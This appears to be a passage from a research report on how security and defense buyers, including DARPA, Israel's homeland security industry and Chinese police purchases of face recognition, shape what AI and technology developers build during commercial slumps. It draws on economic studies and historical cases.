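DARPA's other large AI efforts in these years had less to do with terrorism. In October 2000, almost a year before the September 11 attacks, Congress set a goal for a third of the military's ground combat vehicles to operate without crews by 2015. DARPA already had authority to offer prizes, and in 2003 it announced a race for driverless vehicles through the Mojave Desert.

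The first race, held in 2004, drew applications from 106 teams. None of the 15 finalists got farther than nine miles along the 142-mile course, and DARPA kept its $1 million prize. Eighteen months later, five vehicles finished a 132-mile course, four of them within the time limit. Stanford's car, Stanley, won $2 million. It used machine learning heavily, both in preparation and during the race, and *DARPA's Impact on AI* reports that Stanley's developers thought this contributed significantly to the win. In 2007, six vehicles completed a third race, held among traffic in an urban setting. Carnegie Mellon came first.

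DARPA awarded $5.5 million in prizes over the three races. It had other costs too, but universities, carmakers and hobbyists paid many of the teams' costs. A prize can therefore attract more work than its sponsor pays for, as DARPA's speech tests did. The collapse of the technology market may have made it easier for such teams to recruit engineers, but there is no sign that DARPA timed the races for that reason.

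The military did not get the driverless combat vehicles it wanted by 2015, but Google started a self-driving car project. Sebastian Thrun, who led the Stanford team, recalls that Google cofounder Larry Page watched the 2005 race and later persuaded him to start the project, which became Waymo. Most of Thrun's early team had competed in DARPA's races. Thrun believes self-driving cars would not exist without DARPA, but the agency transformed his career and supported the article in which he said so. It is safer to conclude that the races brought the engineers together and convinced Google that the problem was worth funding.

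DARPA also returned to ambitious general AI in 2002, when it began a program on "cognitive systems" that would learn and reason. Its largest project, the Personalized Assistant that Learns, started the following year. Two teams built software to manage email, schedule meetings, prepare documents and learn a user's habits. The project could end if the software failed a yearly test of how much its performance improved after a week of learning.

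The team at SRI, which had built the robot Shakey, drew on more than 400 researchers at over 25 universities. SRI later used a simpler offshoot of its assistant to start the company Siri, which Apple bought. The military received versions of the assistant for commanders.

DARPA's office assistant project came closer than anything else the agency did in the first slump to protecting AI research in general from the downturn. The agency hired hundreds of AI researchers to work on learning, reasoning and language when private technology funding was near its low point. The project also weakens the claim that security money always favors surveillance systems and weapons, since an office assistant is neither. Its timing looks accidental, because DARPA's managers had wanted to reunite the separate branches of AI, and *DARPA's Impact on AI* does not attribute the decision to unemployment among researchers.

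### Did homeland security rescue Israel's technology sector?

The strongest claim about security demand in a technology slump comes from Naomi Klein, a Canadian journalist, and concerns Israel. In *Laboratory for a Fortressed World*, published in The Nation in 2007, she argues that Israel had the world's most technology-dependent economy when the dot-com bubble burst, and that it then faced its worst year since 1953. After the September 11 attacks, companies that could offer to spot terrorists or seal borders had new customers. Within three years, she writes, Israel had "radically repurposed" large parts of its technology economy. In an interview with New Voices, *Naomi Klein on Putting Jews in Context*, she called the move from dot-com company to security company "a pretty easy jump".

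Some companies did move into the security market. Comverse Infosys, which made recording equipment for customers such as call centers and casinos, expected more business from governments that wanted to intercept communications. Snapshield, an encryption company, launched a product for executives who had become reluctant to travel. A consortium began testing cards that combined face recognition and hand geometry at crossings between Israel and the Palestinian areas, where up to 100,000 people passed each day.

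Israeli venture funds were skeptical of security companies. Around the start of 2002, an investor at Pitango told Globes that biometrics was "a bit too far off". Eli Opper, who had spent 27 years in the defense industry before joining the fund Giza, accepted that security companies might be selling a lot, but thought investors still could not see how to cash out.

The annual totals below show whether venture investment in Israeli companies recovered after September 2001. They are sums of quarterly figures from the accounting firm PwC.

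| Year | Investment ($ millions) |
|---|---|
| 2000 | 3,231 |
| 2001 | 1,600 |
| 2002 | 982 |
| 2003 | 768 |
| 2004 | 1,220 |

Venture capital investment rose from $330 million to $384 million in the last quarter of 2001, then fell to a low of $143 million in the first quarter of 2003, a year and a half after the September 11 attacks. Demand for homeland security did not revive investment quickly, and may not have revived it at all.

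When investment recovered, investors did not clearly favor security. Globes' *2004*, a report on that year's funding, gives life sciences 22 percent of the total, up from 8 percent in 2000. Among companies that received their first foreign investment between 2000 and 2003, 48 percent were in communications and 29 percent in business software, according to an earlier count in Globes' *IVC*. Neither breakdown shows security's share, because a company selling encryption or surveillance software could appear under communications or software.

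Export figures are a better test of Klein's argument, which is mainly about sales abroad. According to an industry association's figures in Globes (2005), Israel's civilian high-tech exports rose 7 percent that year to $11.9 billion. Defense exports stayed at $2.3 billion, so all the growth in high-tech exports came from the civilian side.

The civilian high-tech export total could include security products such as cameras and biometric readers for airports. According to *Development of Israel's Security Industry*, the Israel Export Institute put non-military security exports at $1 billion in 2005. Even if the civilian total included all of that, defense and security together would have made up less than a quarter of high-tech exports.

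Israel's homeland security exports did grow fast. Its exports of civil defense products and services were worth a little under $250 million in 2000. If that figure covers roughly the same goods as the 2005 figure of about $1 billion, these exports quadrupled in five years, a gain of about $750 million. Civilian high-tech exports grew by about that much in 2005 alone. Klein forecast homeland security exports of $1.2 billion for 2007, and Brociner's *Israel and the Klein Doctrine* points out that this was small beside total exports of more than $40 billion. Brociner was disputing Klein's claim that the industry gave Israel a reason to avoid peace, but the comparison also counts against the claim that the industry drove the recovery.

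A simpler explanation is that Israel's technology companies recovered because their American customers and investors did. Bichler and Nitzan (2007), in *Israel’s Roaring Economy*, compared annual growth in the Tel Aviv stock market with growth in the Nasdaq, an American exchange with many technology companies. The correlation for 2001 to 2006 was 0.92. They concluded that the Nasdaq could account for 92 percent of the variation in Tel Aviv, but the correct figure is the square of the correlation, about 85 percent, which is still very high. However, the correlation is weak evidence of which products Israeli companies were making, because a market can rise with the Nasdaq while the companies in it change their business.

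Klein is therefore right that a new industry grew quickly, but probably wrong that it rescued the old one. The 2005 trade figures are less useful for judging 2002, when a few security contracts might have kept struggling companies alive. The best evidence would be individual companies' sales in 2002, which might support a weaker version of her argument.

Neve Gordon, an Israeli political scientist, is sometimes read alongside Klein, but he explains the industry mainly by what came before the crash. Gordon's *The Political Economy of Israel's Homeland Security* traces it to the country's military, arms makers and technology companies, and to their experience of conflict, which foreign buyers value. He told The Intercept for *How Israel Became a Hub for Surveillance Technology* (2016) that the Israeli military was developing software in 1960, nine years before the country had a software industry.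 Veterans face few legal limits on turning ideas from their service into products, and the occupied territories provide a place to test them.

Two companies fit Gordon's longer view. The Mer Group won a police contract for hundreds of cameras in Jerusalem's Old City in 1999, before the crash and the attacks. NetLine first sold its cellphone jammers to theaters and hospitals, but turned to security before September 2001 because regulators in most places would not allow civilian use. Someone who looked only at its products in 2002 could easily attribute that change to the attacks or the slump.

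### Venture capital from 2021 to 2024

Outside equity investment in American start-ups, including by individuals and large companies, almost halved between 2021 and 2023. Year-end reports from PitchBook and the National Venture Capital Association put the total at about $330 billion in 2021, $238 billion in 2022, $171 billion in 2023 and $209 billion in 2024. Stanford University's AI Index found that private investment in AI worldwide fell by about 27 percent in 2022. It fell again in 2023, although funding for generative AI, which produces text and images, rose nearly eightfold that year.

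The data company Dealroom and the NATO Innovation Fund, a venture fund backed by NATO countries, estimated that European start-ups in defense, security and resilience raised a record $5.2 billion in 2024, about 30 percent more than in 2022. European venture investment as a whole fell by 45 percent over the same period. By those estimates, their share of European venture investment rose from roughly 4 percent to 10 percent.

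The 30 percent rise to $5.2 billion was a gain of only $1.2 billion, while European venture investment as a whole fell by tens of billions over the same period. The definition is also broad, since "resilience" includes many companies that sell to civilians. Start-ups also have an incentive to call themselves dual-use when investors want defense companies, so some of the growth may come from existing businesses that changed how they describe themselves.

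American figures for defense technology vary even more with the definition, because providers disagree on whether to count rockets, satellites and cybersecurity. A single company can also change the total. Anduril, which makes military drones and surveillance towers, raised almost $1.5 billion in December 2022, during the slump, and about the same amount in 2024.

These are private investments, not purchases by security agencies, so they reflect what investors expected the agencies to buy. After the invasion of Ukraine, European governments promised larger defense budgets and drones became important on the battlefield. Investors may have moved to defense for those reasons or because consumer software looked unattractive, and the totals would be the same either way.

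### Companies that turned to the military

Skydio, an American company founded in 2014, first sold self-flying drones that could follow and film a cyclist or skier. In August 2023 it stopped selling drones to consumers but kept selling to companies, police and the military. The timing makes this look like a response to the slump.

Skydio introduced a drone for professional and government users in 2020, during the boom. In early February 2022, about three weeks before Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the Army chose Skydio to supply small reconnaissance drones under a contract worth up to about $100 million. Trade policy probably influenced Skydio's move toward government customers more than either the slump or the war did. The Chinese company DJI dominated the consumer market with cheaper products, and Skydio was losing to it among hobbyists. In late 2019 Congress barred the Pentagon from buying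 Chinese drones, so Skydio did not have to compete with DJI for the Army's business.

The slump had a clearer effect on self-driving companies. Argo AI, which had about 2,000 employees and backing from Ford and Volkswagen, closed in October 2022. Two months later, Kodiak Robotics, a developer of self-driving trucks, won a two-year, $49.9 million Army contract to adapt its software for military ground vehicles. Kodiak's founder, Don Burnette, had worked on Google's self-driving project, so the Army was buying knowledge that DARPA's races had helped to gather.

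The Army contract was valuable to a company of Kodiak's size, but it would not have saved Argo. It gave Kodiak another source of income while the company continued to develop trucks for commercial freight.

Robotic Research had built autonomous systems for the military since 2002. In late 2021 it raised $228 million to expand into commercial vehicles, but by 2024 it had renamed itself Forterra and was again concentrating on defense. This history fits the slump explanation better than Skydio's does, because the company turned to commercial work when venture money was plentiful and back to defense when that money became scarce. The war could still have influenced its return.

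One could separate the two causes by comparing companies with similar technology and similar financial trouble but different chances of selling to the military. If those with military prospects changed direction and the rest only shrank, security demand was part of the cause. Comparing companies that had several years of cash with those that were about to run out would show the effect of the slump. Three companies are too few for a convincing comparison, especially when failed companies are harder to find than survivors.

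In the years before the 2022 slump, venture capital was abundant and private investment in AI was rising quickly. The Pentagon opened an office in Silicon Valley in 2015 to buy commercial technology. In 2017 it started Project Maven, which used AI to find objects in drone video, and Anduril's founders started their company the same year. Evidently, security demand for AI could grow without a commercial slump, and a company could build a business on it while civilian customers were still easy to find.

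## How does a security buyer change what developers build?

A security buyer changes what developers build mainly by making one product a safer investment than another. Causal studies suggest that defense money usually leads companies to do more research of their own, but they contain less evidence about what that research is for. In the one study that compares ways of choosing projects, companies that had to follow narrow specifications gained little except a better chance of another research award.

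### Expected market size

Companies choose research projects partly by how much they expect to sell. Economists call the resulting pattern directed technical change. *Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, 2002) describes two forces behind it. The price effect encourages inventions that work with scarce resources, because the goods made with them are expensive. The market size effect encourages inventions that work with abundant resources, because more people can use those inventions. The market size effect is stronger when one resource can easily replace another.

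Acemoglu's theory is about resources such as skilled and unskilled labor, so it applies to security agencies only by analogy. An agency that buys target recognition software gives developers a reason to work on it by enlarging the market, and a second reason if the agency also pays more than civilian customers would.

Drug research gives some idea of how strongly developers respond to market size. Acemoglu and Linn (2004), in *Market Size in Innovation*, used U.S. demographic trends to isolate changes in demand that drug companies had not caused. They found that a 1 percent larger market attracted 4 to 6 percent more new drugs. Dubois, De Mouzon and colleagues, in *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation*, used deaths from each group of diseases and national incomes for a similar purpose. They estimated a far weaker response, with a 10 percent larger market attracting about 2.5 percent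 more new drugs.

If AI developers responded like drug companies, a security budget that enlarged the market for a capability by 10 percent would raise the number of new products by about 50 percent on the first estimate and 2.5 percent on the second. The range is too wide for forecasting, but in both studies a larger market attracts more invention. Hémous and Olsen, in *Directed Technical Change in Labor and Environmental Economics*, likewise conclude that the direction of technology responds to economic incentives.

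A security buyer who changes the direction of AI development doesn't necessarily make it worse. *Distorted Innovation* (Acemoglu, 2023) presents rough estimates suggesting that markets already steer innovation in substantially wrong directions in industrial automation, health care and energy.

### A worked example

Suppose a company has only enough engineers to build one version of a product, civilian or security, and either version costs 50 to develop. In good times, the civilian version has a 30 percent chance of earning 200 and otherwise earns nothing. In a slump, that chance falls to 10 percent. A security agency will pay 55 for the security version in good times or in a slump.

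| | Expected gain from the civilian version | Gain from the security version |
|---|---|---|
| Good times | 30% × 200 − 50 = 10 | 55 − 50 = 5 |
| Slump | 10% × 200 − 50 = −30 | 55 − 50 = 5 |

The company builds the civilian version in good times and the security version in a slump, even though the agency has not raised its offer. The company switches once the civilian version's chance of success drops below 27.5 percent, so even a mild slump would be enough to change its choice.

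Without the agency, the company would build nothing in the slump, so the contract adds a security product without displacing a civilian one. In good times, the agency would have to pay more than 60 to displace the civilian version.

The result also depends on how much work the two versions share, because finishing the security version can make the civilian one cheap enough to build during a slump. Suppose a company that has finished the security version can adapt it for civilians at a cost of 10. Even in a slump, a 10 percent chance of earning 200 is worth 20, so the expected gain is 10 and the company builds both versions. If the versions share so little work that adapting the product costs more than 20, the company builds only the security version and leaves the civilian one until the recovery.

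Expected gains also leave out the risk of going broke. Even in good times, the civilian version has a 70 percent chance of losing the whole 50. A start-up that could not survive that loss might take the security contract during a boom, while a company with plenty of cash could keep risking money on civilian customers.

### From the first contract to lock-in

Security agencies rarely guarantee payment as plainly as in this example. More often, an agency pays for research and the company expects a production contract if the research succeeds. That expectation can lead a company to spend heavily. In July 2021, Jeff Bezos's space company, Blue Origin, offered to spend up to $2 billion of its own money to stay in NASA's competition to develop a lunar lander. NASA is a civilian agency, but a weapons maker competing to supply the only customer for a missile has the same incentive.

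The buyer's specifications then influence the developer's choices about accuracy, weight, speed and operating conditions. A security agency may insist on qualities that civilians would not pay for. Doug Beck, while director of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, complained that all substantial military funding depends on written requirements. He compared this to asking Henry Ford's customers what they wanted and being told "faster horses".

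An agency can also give a developer data that its competitors cannot get. Chinese face recognition contracts are the best-studied case. Exclusive data helps the company gain a lead, which it may keep in both the security and civilian markets if the data is also useful for civilian products. DARPA's shared tests had a different effect because they gave many laboratories the same data.

Security work also trains engineers. Those who have spent years on a problem often keep working on it for another employer, as the veterans of DARPA's driverless races did at Google. They can use their skills to move research in a new direction long after the original funding stops.

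Users may become locked into a design. They learn to operate it, write software for it and connect other equipment to it, until replacing it would cost more than putting up with its faults. Other developers then have good reason to build for that design too. Security money spent before a design is settled can therefore have a longer-lasting effect than the same amount spent afterward.

### Defense research and private research

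*The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, 2025) tests whether companies do less research of their own when the government pays for some. It uses data on industries in OECD countries and on individual French companies. Governments may favor industries that are about to grow anyway, so a simple comparison could be misleading. The paper therefore uses predicted changes in defense research to isolate changes in government funding that are unlikely to depend on an industry's prospects.

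*The Role of Government Procurement in American Innovation* (Cioaca, 2025) cites an earlier version of a study that found government money attracts private money. In that version, which covered 12,539 French companies, each additional euro of government research funding led to about 85 cents of additional private research.

This estimate mainly measures the amount of spending, and the extra 85 cents could have gone to weapons, civilian goods or methods useful for both. But it does imply a shift between industries. If a defense ministry spends more on electronics than on farming, electronics companies will also add more of their own money, which magnifies the ministry's choice. Part of the increase may reduce research in other industries if they compete for the same researchers.

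A government can also redirect private research by changing what it buys. Slavtchev and Wiederhold studied American states from 1999 to 2009 and found, according to Cioaca, that private research spending rose by 21 cents for each dollar of purchases the government moved from low-tech to high-tech industries. This result comes closer than the French one to measuring the direction of research, though "high-tech" is a very broad category.

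Small companies may respond differently. An older study by Wallsten found that awards from the Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) program replaced money the winners would have spent on research themselves. A small company may have only one project to spend money on, while a large one can match the government's contribution or start a related project.

### The promise of a production contract

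*Guaranteed Demand and Corporate R&D* (Belenzon and Cioaca, 2025) explains why a company might spend its own money on research when the government is already paying for it. In the paper's model, two companies compete to design the better prototype. The government can see which prototype is better, but not how hard each company worked on it. It can pay separately for research and production, or pay less for the research and give the winner the production contract too.

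Combining research and production in one contract can produce a better product at a lower total cost. The winner accepts less money for research because it expects to make up the difference in production. The combined contract has no advantage if the research companies can't also manufacture.

Belenzon and Cioaca tested this idea by matching $4.2 trillion in federal contracts from 1980 to 2015 to publicly traded American companies. The contracts came from all federal agencies, although the Pentagon awarded 69 percent of the money. The researchers used several sources of variation that individual companies did not control, including unexpected gains in agencies' budgets. They also compared companies before and after the end of the Cold War, when the government's priorities changed abruptly.

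According to Cioaca, an additional $10 million in research contracts led a company to spend $5.3 million more of its own money on research. Its scientists published 3 percent more papers, and it employed 12 percent more renowned scientists, but its number of patents did not change. The effect was limited to large companies that could both develop and manufacture their products.

Investors also seem to expect more from a research contract than the work it pays for. Cioaca estimates from stock prices around award announcements that a contract raised a company's market value by an average of 19 times the contract's potential revenue. Most of this value went to large companies.

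The implied promise does not appear in contracts, so Belenzon and Cioaca had to infer it from where the effect appeared. Large companies may also find it easier to hire scientists or turn research into papers, which could account for part of the pattern. But the promise would explain why the extra spending appears among companies that could expect to manufacture the result.

The results suggest that security demand moves large companies toward basic science. An earlier version of the study, *Guaranteed Markets and Corporate Scientific Research* (Belenzon and Cioaca, 2021), found an effect on papers that the company's own patents did not cite and on papers that competitors' patents cited. Some of the knowledge was therefore useful to companies that had no part in the contract. The absence of extra patents doesn't rule out an influence on products, because only about 1.5 percent of government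 research contracts awarded from 2000 to 2013 had led to patents.

Developers' incentives also depend on which agency sponsors them. The Army, Navy and Air Force each awarded more than $2 trillion in contracts between 1980 and 2015, mostly for production. DARPA awarded less than $14 billion, 91 percent of it for research. The armed services could therefore reward a successful developer with a large order, while DARPA had to rely on a service wanting the result. This is consistent with the fate of the Autonomous Land Vehicle, which DARPA funded without an Army requirement for it.

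The promise has also become less reliable. A 1994 law encouraged agencies to buy more commercial products, and agencies have increasingly separated research contracts from production contracts. Belenzon and Cioaca find that research contracts now attract less private research. An AI developer today has less reason than a Cold War contractor did to expect a research award to lead to guaranteed business.

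### Open and specified competitions at the Air Force

In *Opening up Military Innovation* (2024), Sabrina Howell, Jason Rathje and colleagues studied the Air Force's part of the SBIR program. Two of them had ties to their subject: Rathje worked for the Air Force, and Howell served as an unpaid government employee to do the study.

In a conventional competition, the Air Force specifies in detail what it wants. In one, it sought an affordable, durable, conductive coating to replace silver paint on advanced aircraft. In 2018 it also began holding open competitions, in which companies could propose any technology they thought the Air Force might need. A first-stage open award paid about $50,000 for three months of work, compared with $150,000 for nine months in the conventional program.

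Three evaluators scored each proposal independently, and the available budget determined how many could win. Howell and colleagues compared companies that scored just above the cutoff for winning with companies that scored just below it. These companies should be much alike, so later differences between them are probably effects of the award. The main sample has 2,283 companies that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won an SBIR award.

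| Later outcome | Effect of winning an open award | Effect of winning a conventional award |
|---|---|---|
| Defense contract outside SBIR | +11.4 percentage points | −8.6 points (not significant) |
| Venture capital investment | about +12 points | None detected |
| Any patent | +8.9 points | Negative (weakly significant) |
| Patent drawing on an unusually wide range of fields | +7 points | None detected |
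| Further SBIR awards | None detected | Positive (weakly significant) |

The smaller, less specific awards had the larger effects. Howell and colleagues think these awards let companies introduce the military to technologies it had not known about or had not realized it could use. A company could then tell investors that a large customer was interested. The conventional awards mainly helped companies win more awards of the same kind, which is a form of lock-in.

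The open competitions may have succeeded because they attracted different applicants, including more companies that already had venture capital. But the results did not depend on the youngest or smallest companies. Among 507 companies that had applied to the conventional program before trying an open competition, winning the open award still raised the chance of a later defense contract by about 15 percentage points. Within the conventional program, winners of less specific competitions later produced more patents than winners of the most specific ones.

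Open competitions appear to let civilian technology influence what the military buys, which complicates the idea that security money pulls developers toward security products. A company may keep developing the technology it already had and find a military use for it, in which case the money changes the application more than the research. Anduril's first government contract was an open Air Force award in 2019, although one successful company can't show what the award caused.

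Howell and colleagues tracked companies rather than individual inventions, so a company's later defense contract could be for something unrelated to its original award. The awards were also small. A specification attached to a $50 million production contract might change a company's plans far more than one attached to $150,000 of research. Their result is good evidence that narrow topics are a poor way to start new technologies, but weak evidence that specifications never matter.

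### Integrated circuits

The integrated circuit, which puts many electronic components on one chip, gives an idea of how long a military buyer's influence can last. Military demand started the market for these circuits, but the market soon outgrew that demand. Haigh notes in Communications of the ACM that military and aerospace projects gave Silicon Valley's semiconductor industry its start. Belenzon and Cioaca cite David Mowery's argument that a contract to supply missile guidance systems was the "prize" that led Texas Instruments to develop the integrated circuit.

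In 1962, American defense and space agencies, directly or through their contractors, bought essentially every integrated circuit the country produced. John Tilton's *International Diffusion of Technology* (1971) puts their share at 37 percent by 1968. Over those six years, the average price fell from $50 to $2.33 and total sales rose from $4 million to $312 million.

The government's share of chip sales fell because civilian sales grew faster. The agencies' own purchases still rose, from about $4 million to $115 million by Tilton's figures. They had paid high prices while manufacturers were still learning to make the chips, and computer companies could buy once prices came down.

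Military buyers wanted circuits that were small, light and reliable, and makers of civilian computers wanted much the same. The early military orders therefore seem to have affected the timing of the industry's growth more than the products it eventually made. In terms of the worked example, adapting the security version for civilians cost very little.

Military demand did not guarantee a new chip's success. In the 1980s DARPA and the missile defense program supported gallium arsenide chips, which were expected to run faster than silicon and withstand more radiation. According to *ARPA and SCI*, these chips never replaced silicon outside a small niche, even though chipmakers had strong commercial reasons to look for an alternative.

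### Machine tools

The historian David Noble argues in *Forces of Production* (1984) that the Air Force had a lasting influence on the design of numerically controlled machine tools, which cut and shape metal parts by following coded instructions for each movement. The Air Force began funding the technology in 1949 because it wanted to cut the complicated curved parts of new aircraft, and engineers at MIT designed a system for that job.

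Numerically controlled machine tools were expensive, and few companies outside the aircraft industry wanted them. In the 1950s the Air Force paid for more than a hundred and placed them in its contractors' factories. It also supported APT, a programming language for the tools that at first required a large computer. Aircraft companies could afford the tools and the computer because the government was paying, but most small workshops could not.

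Record-playback was a simpler alternative to numerical control. A skilled machinist made the first part by hand while the machine recorded the movements, which it then repeated to make copies. Noble argues that military requirements helped push this approach aside. He also argues that managers preferred numerical control because it moved decisions from machinists to the office, so by his account the Air Force was not the only cause.

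Record-playback also had a technical weakness, since it could not easily produce shapes that were too difficult for a machinist to cut. Japanese manufacturers later sold large numbers of simpler, cheaper computer-controlled machines to small workshops. Their success suggests that the Air Force's design had not met the needs of many civilian customers, but by then cheap microprocessors had made a simple machine much easier to build. Noble's case is persuasive about the early design but less so about what the industry would have built without military money.

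The Air Force probably had more influence on the design of machine tools than military buyers had on integrated circuits because its needs differed more from those of civilian customers. AI could follow either pattern. A language model that summarizes intelligence reports needs many of the same abilities as one that summarizes business documents. Software that identifies tanks has few civilian customers, so its developers have less reason to depart from what the military wants.

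### Did researchers simply follow their own interests?

All these mechanisms assume that developers respond to what the sponsor wants. Many early AI researchers may instead have taken ARPA's money, which came with few conditions, and worked on whatever interested them. Philip Agre, who trained at MIT, wrote in a passage Haigh quotes that if AI was a servant of the military, "it enjoyed a wildly indulgent master." Marvin Minsky claimed that Defense Department money was less intellectually corrosive than money from the Commerce or Education Department would have been.

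These recollections come from people who benefited from the arrangement. The historian Paul Edwards takes the opposite view in *The Closed World*, arguing that under ARPA's influence AI became part of an impossible effort to protect the United States inside a bubble of high technology. He also thinks the military's concern with command and control fundamentally shaped Licklider's vision of interactive computing.

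Both accounts can be partly right, because a sponsor can influence a field without telling anyone what to do. It can fund researchers whose interests already suit it, and their students and methods will spread. Those researchers may feel free, while others with different interests get less money.

A sponsor can also make certain kinds of work cheaper. DARPA paid for MOSIS, a service that manufactured experimental chips for students and researchers. According to *ARPA and SCI*, users could email a design and receive a working chip within two months for a few hundred dollars. The service handled 1,880 projects in 1989, including some for parallel computers that DARPA wanted to encourage. The designers chose what to make, but many could not have afforded to make a chip without DARPA's help.

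The objection is strongest for the loosely supervised research of the 1960s, when a laboratory could satisfy its sponsor with interesting results. It is much weaker for procurement, because an agency that buys a surveillance system can test it and refuse to pay if it doesn't work. Engineers therefore have less freedom to substitute a project of their own.

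## What do studies of surveillance purchasing show?

After Chinese police forces bought face recognition software, their suppliers released more products for both the government and private customers. This is the best-measured evidence that security agencies can change what AI developers build. Most of it comes from the economists Martin Beraja, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, who wrote two of the three studies below with Andrew Kao. The evidence that such purchases would continue through a downturn is much weaker, because the contract records stop in 2019.

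### Matching contracts to companies

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) asked in *AI-tocracy* whether AI and autocratic government strengthen each other. After protests, a local government might buy face recognition to prevent more. The government becomes more secure if the technology works, and it can buy better software next time if the contract helps the supplier improve its product.

To test this, Beraja and colleagues started with nearly 3 million Chinese government contracts from 2013 to 2019. They identified 7,837 Chinese companies that made face recognition software and found 28,023 contracts between these companies and public security agencies. In one 2018 contract, a city police department in Heilongjiang Province ordered a system that could handle at least 30 million facial images. The public security category covers police, border control and national security units. It also includes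 some offices that run "smart city" projects, so it is slightly broader than security demand.

The data on unrest came from GDELT, a database of events that software extracts from news reports. The data covered 9,267 local protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020.

The researchers measured innovation by counting the new software and major upgrades that Chinese companies must register. A neural network trained on 13,000 human-labeled products sorted the software by intended customer. Its median accuracy was 72 percent, so some of the software it classed as commercial may have been for the government. To limit this error, the researchers left products with no clear customer out of the commercial category.

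### Protests and police purchases

Local governments bought more face recognition after unrest. Beraja and colleagues tracked each prefecture (a unit below the province, usually a city and its surroundings) over time and removed the effects of nationwide changes in each quarter. When unrest rose by one standard deviation (a measure of typical variation), purchases rose by 0.20 standard deviations in the next quarter, and the effect then faded.

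A local economic shock could have caused both the unrest and the purchases, so the researchers used weather to predict unrest. When people were protesting elsewhere in China, conditions such as thunder helped predict whether unrest would break out in a prefecture. Unrest predicted in this way raised purchases by 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations. Weather alone did not predict purchases, which makes it unlikely that storms affected police budgets in some other way.

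The effect is modest. The average prefecture had 2.4 episodes of unrest and 1.7 public security contracts per quarter. Converted using the study's standard deviations, the estimates imply that about 18 extra episodes led to 0.7 extra contracts, or 1.3 by the weather-based estimate. At these rates, unrest would account for only 5 to 10 percent of average purchases. Chinese agencies evidently had other reasons to buy, possibly including ordinary crime and traffic control.

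### Did face recognition reduce unrest?

Unrest had often been highest in the places that bought the most face recognition, so simply comparing places could make the technology look useless or even harmful. Beraja and colleagues tested whether weather that favored unrest increased it less where the police already had more face recognition.

An extra standard deviation of past purchases reduced the effect of the weather by about a quarter. The reduction was about half where the police had also bought more high-resolution cameras. Cameras without face recognition made no detectable difference. Police forces also hired fewer people a year after buying the technology, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks. This suggests that they were using the software.

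This result is less secure than the one on purchases. Although the weather was random, police chose whether to invest in face recognition, and those who did may have tightened control in other ways too. Local enthusiasm for technology probably doesn't explain the result, because face recognition in public banks, hospitals and schools had no clear effect on unrest. The results were also similar for protests and for less sensitive kinds of unrest, which is evidence against the possibility that better censorship reduced news reports of protests without reducing the protests.

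If the police believe the software works, they have a reason to keep paying for it when private investors lose interest. DARPA lacked that reason in the late 1980s because its managers had come to share investors' doubts about expert systems.

### What the suppliers built afterward

Beraja and colleagues then compared companies' software releases before and after their first police contract from a place with above-median unrest. Two years after the contract, these companies had released about 10 more products than they otherwise would have, an increase of almost 50 percent. About five of the extra products were for commercial customers and three or four for the government. The companies had not been growing unusually fast before they won the contracts.

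Any government contract might help a company by giving it money or connections. The researchers therefore also compared the police suppliers with companies whose first contract came from another public body, such as a hospital or school, in a place with as much unrest. The police suppliers still released about 10 more products, including 5.5 more commercial ones.

Adjusting for company size and contract value reduced that advantage to four products, two of them commercial, and neither figure was statistically significant. The researchers consider this kind of adjustment too strict, because a large payment is one of the ways a contract helps. When they used the weather to identify unrest, the adjusted differences were about as small but statistically significant. Police contracts probably have an effect of their own, but part of the 10-product advantage may reflect bigger companies and bigger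 payments.

Face recognition companies without contracts did not seem to suffer. In places with unrest, they released 24 more products over the following two years. That increase is more than twice the estimated effect of winning a contract, so something else about those places was probably helping software companies.

The study is good evidence that police contracts increased the output of face recognition software. But it includes only face recognition companies, as the researchers acknowledge, so it can't show whether the contracts held back other kinds of AI. If an engineer leaves medical imaging to work on face recognition, the study counts the new software but not the medical software the engineer would otherwise have written.

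### Access to police data

Police contracts can help companies develop commercial software because they come with data. A face recognition program improves by training on many images of the same people from different angles, and street cameras supply more of these than private companies can usually collect. A company can train a program to follow a face from one police camera to another, then adapt it for a store that wants to track shoppers. As in the previous section's example, the commercial version is cheap to build because it reuses work done for the government version.

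But a contract that gives a company more data can also reduce its commercial output. The company may move engineers to government work, or use police video instead of gathering data from private customers.

Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022), in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, tested which effect was larger by comparing only companies that had won a public security contract. They called a company's first contract data-rich if it came from a prefecture with an above-median number of high-resolution cameras per resident, and data-scarce otherwise. Since both groups worked for the police, the difference between them should mainly reflect the data.

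The table shows how many more products the companies had released three years after the first contract. The figures for data-rich contracts are sums of the study's estimates.

| Intended customer | Data-scarce contract | Data-rich contract | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial | 5.8 | 7.7 | 1.9 |
| Government | 5.6 | 8.5 | 2.9 |

The extra data increased commercial software output by about 20 percent of its pre-contract level. But companies with data-scarce contracts had most of the same growth. The data-rich contracts also shifted output slightly toward the government, whose share of the products in the table rose from 49 to 53 percent.

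The companies also released more software for storing and managing data, so they may have learned skills that helped with all their products. Adjusting for how much of this software each company had written before the contract barely changed the result. Beraja and colleagues take this as a sign that much of the benefit came directly from reusing the data or the programs trained on it.

Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman did not observe what data each company received, so they inferred it from the number of cameras. Winners of data-rich contracts were also larger, averaging about $35 million in capital compared with $20 million for winners of other contracts. However, they had not been releasing commercial software faster before the contract, and the result held after adjusting for company age, capital and earlier output. It also held when contracts from Beijing and Shanghai were left out. In *Discussion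 of Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2021)*, Bombardini (2021) credited an early version of the study, along with the work that became *AI-tocracy*, as the first to show that government purchases of AI software significantly benefit commercial AI.

Commercial software is sold to private customers, but it may have the same capabilities as software sold to the police. Software that tracks shoppers through a store is still surveillance software. Growth in commercial products is therefore compatible with the claim that security demand favors surveillance. It may even strengthen that claim, because private customers then help pay for the capability that the police first wanted.

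### Where the technology is sold

*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,636 international deals for surveillance AI, mainly face recognition, between 2008 and 2021. China was the largest exporter with 250 deals, followed by the United States with 215. The table gives the average number of deals per importing country, for the 100 largest economies.

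| Seller | Mature democracies | Weak democracies and autocracies |
|---|---|---|
| All exporters | 18.2 | 8.5 |
| China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |

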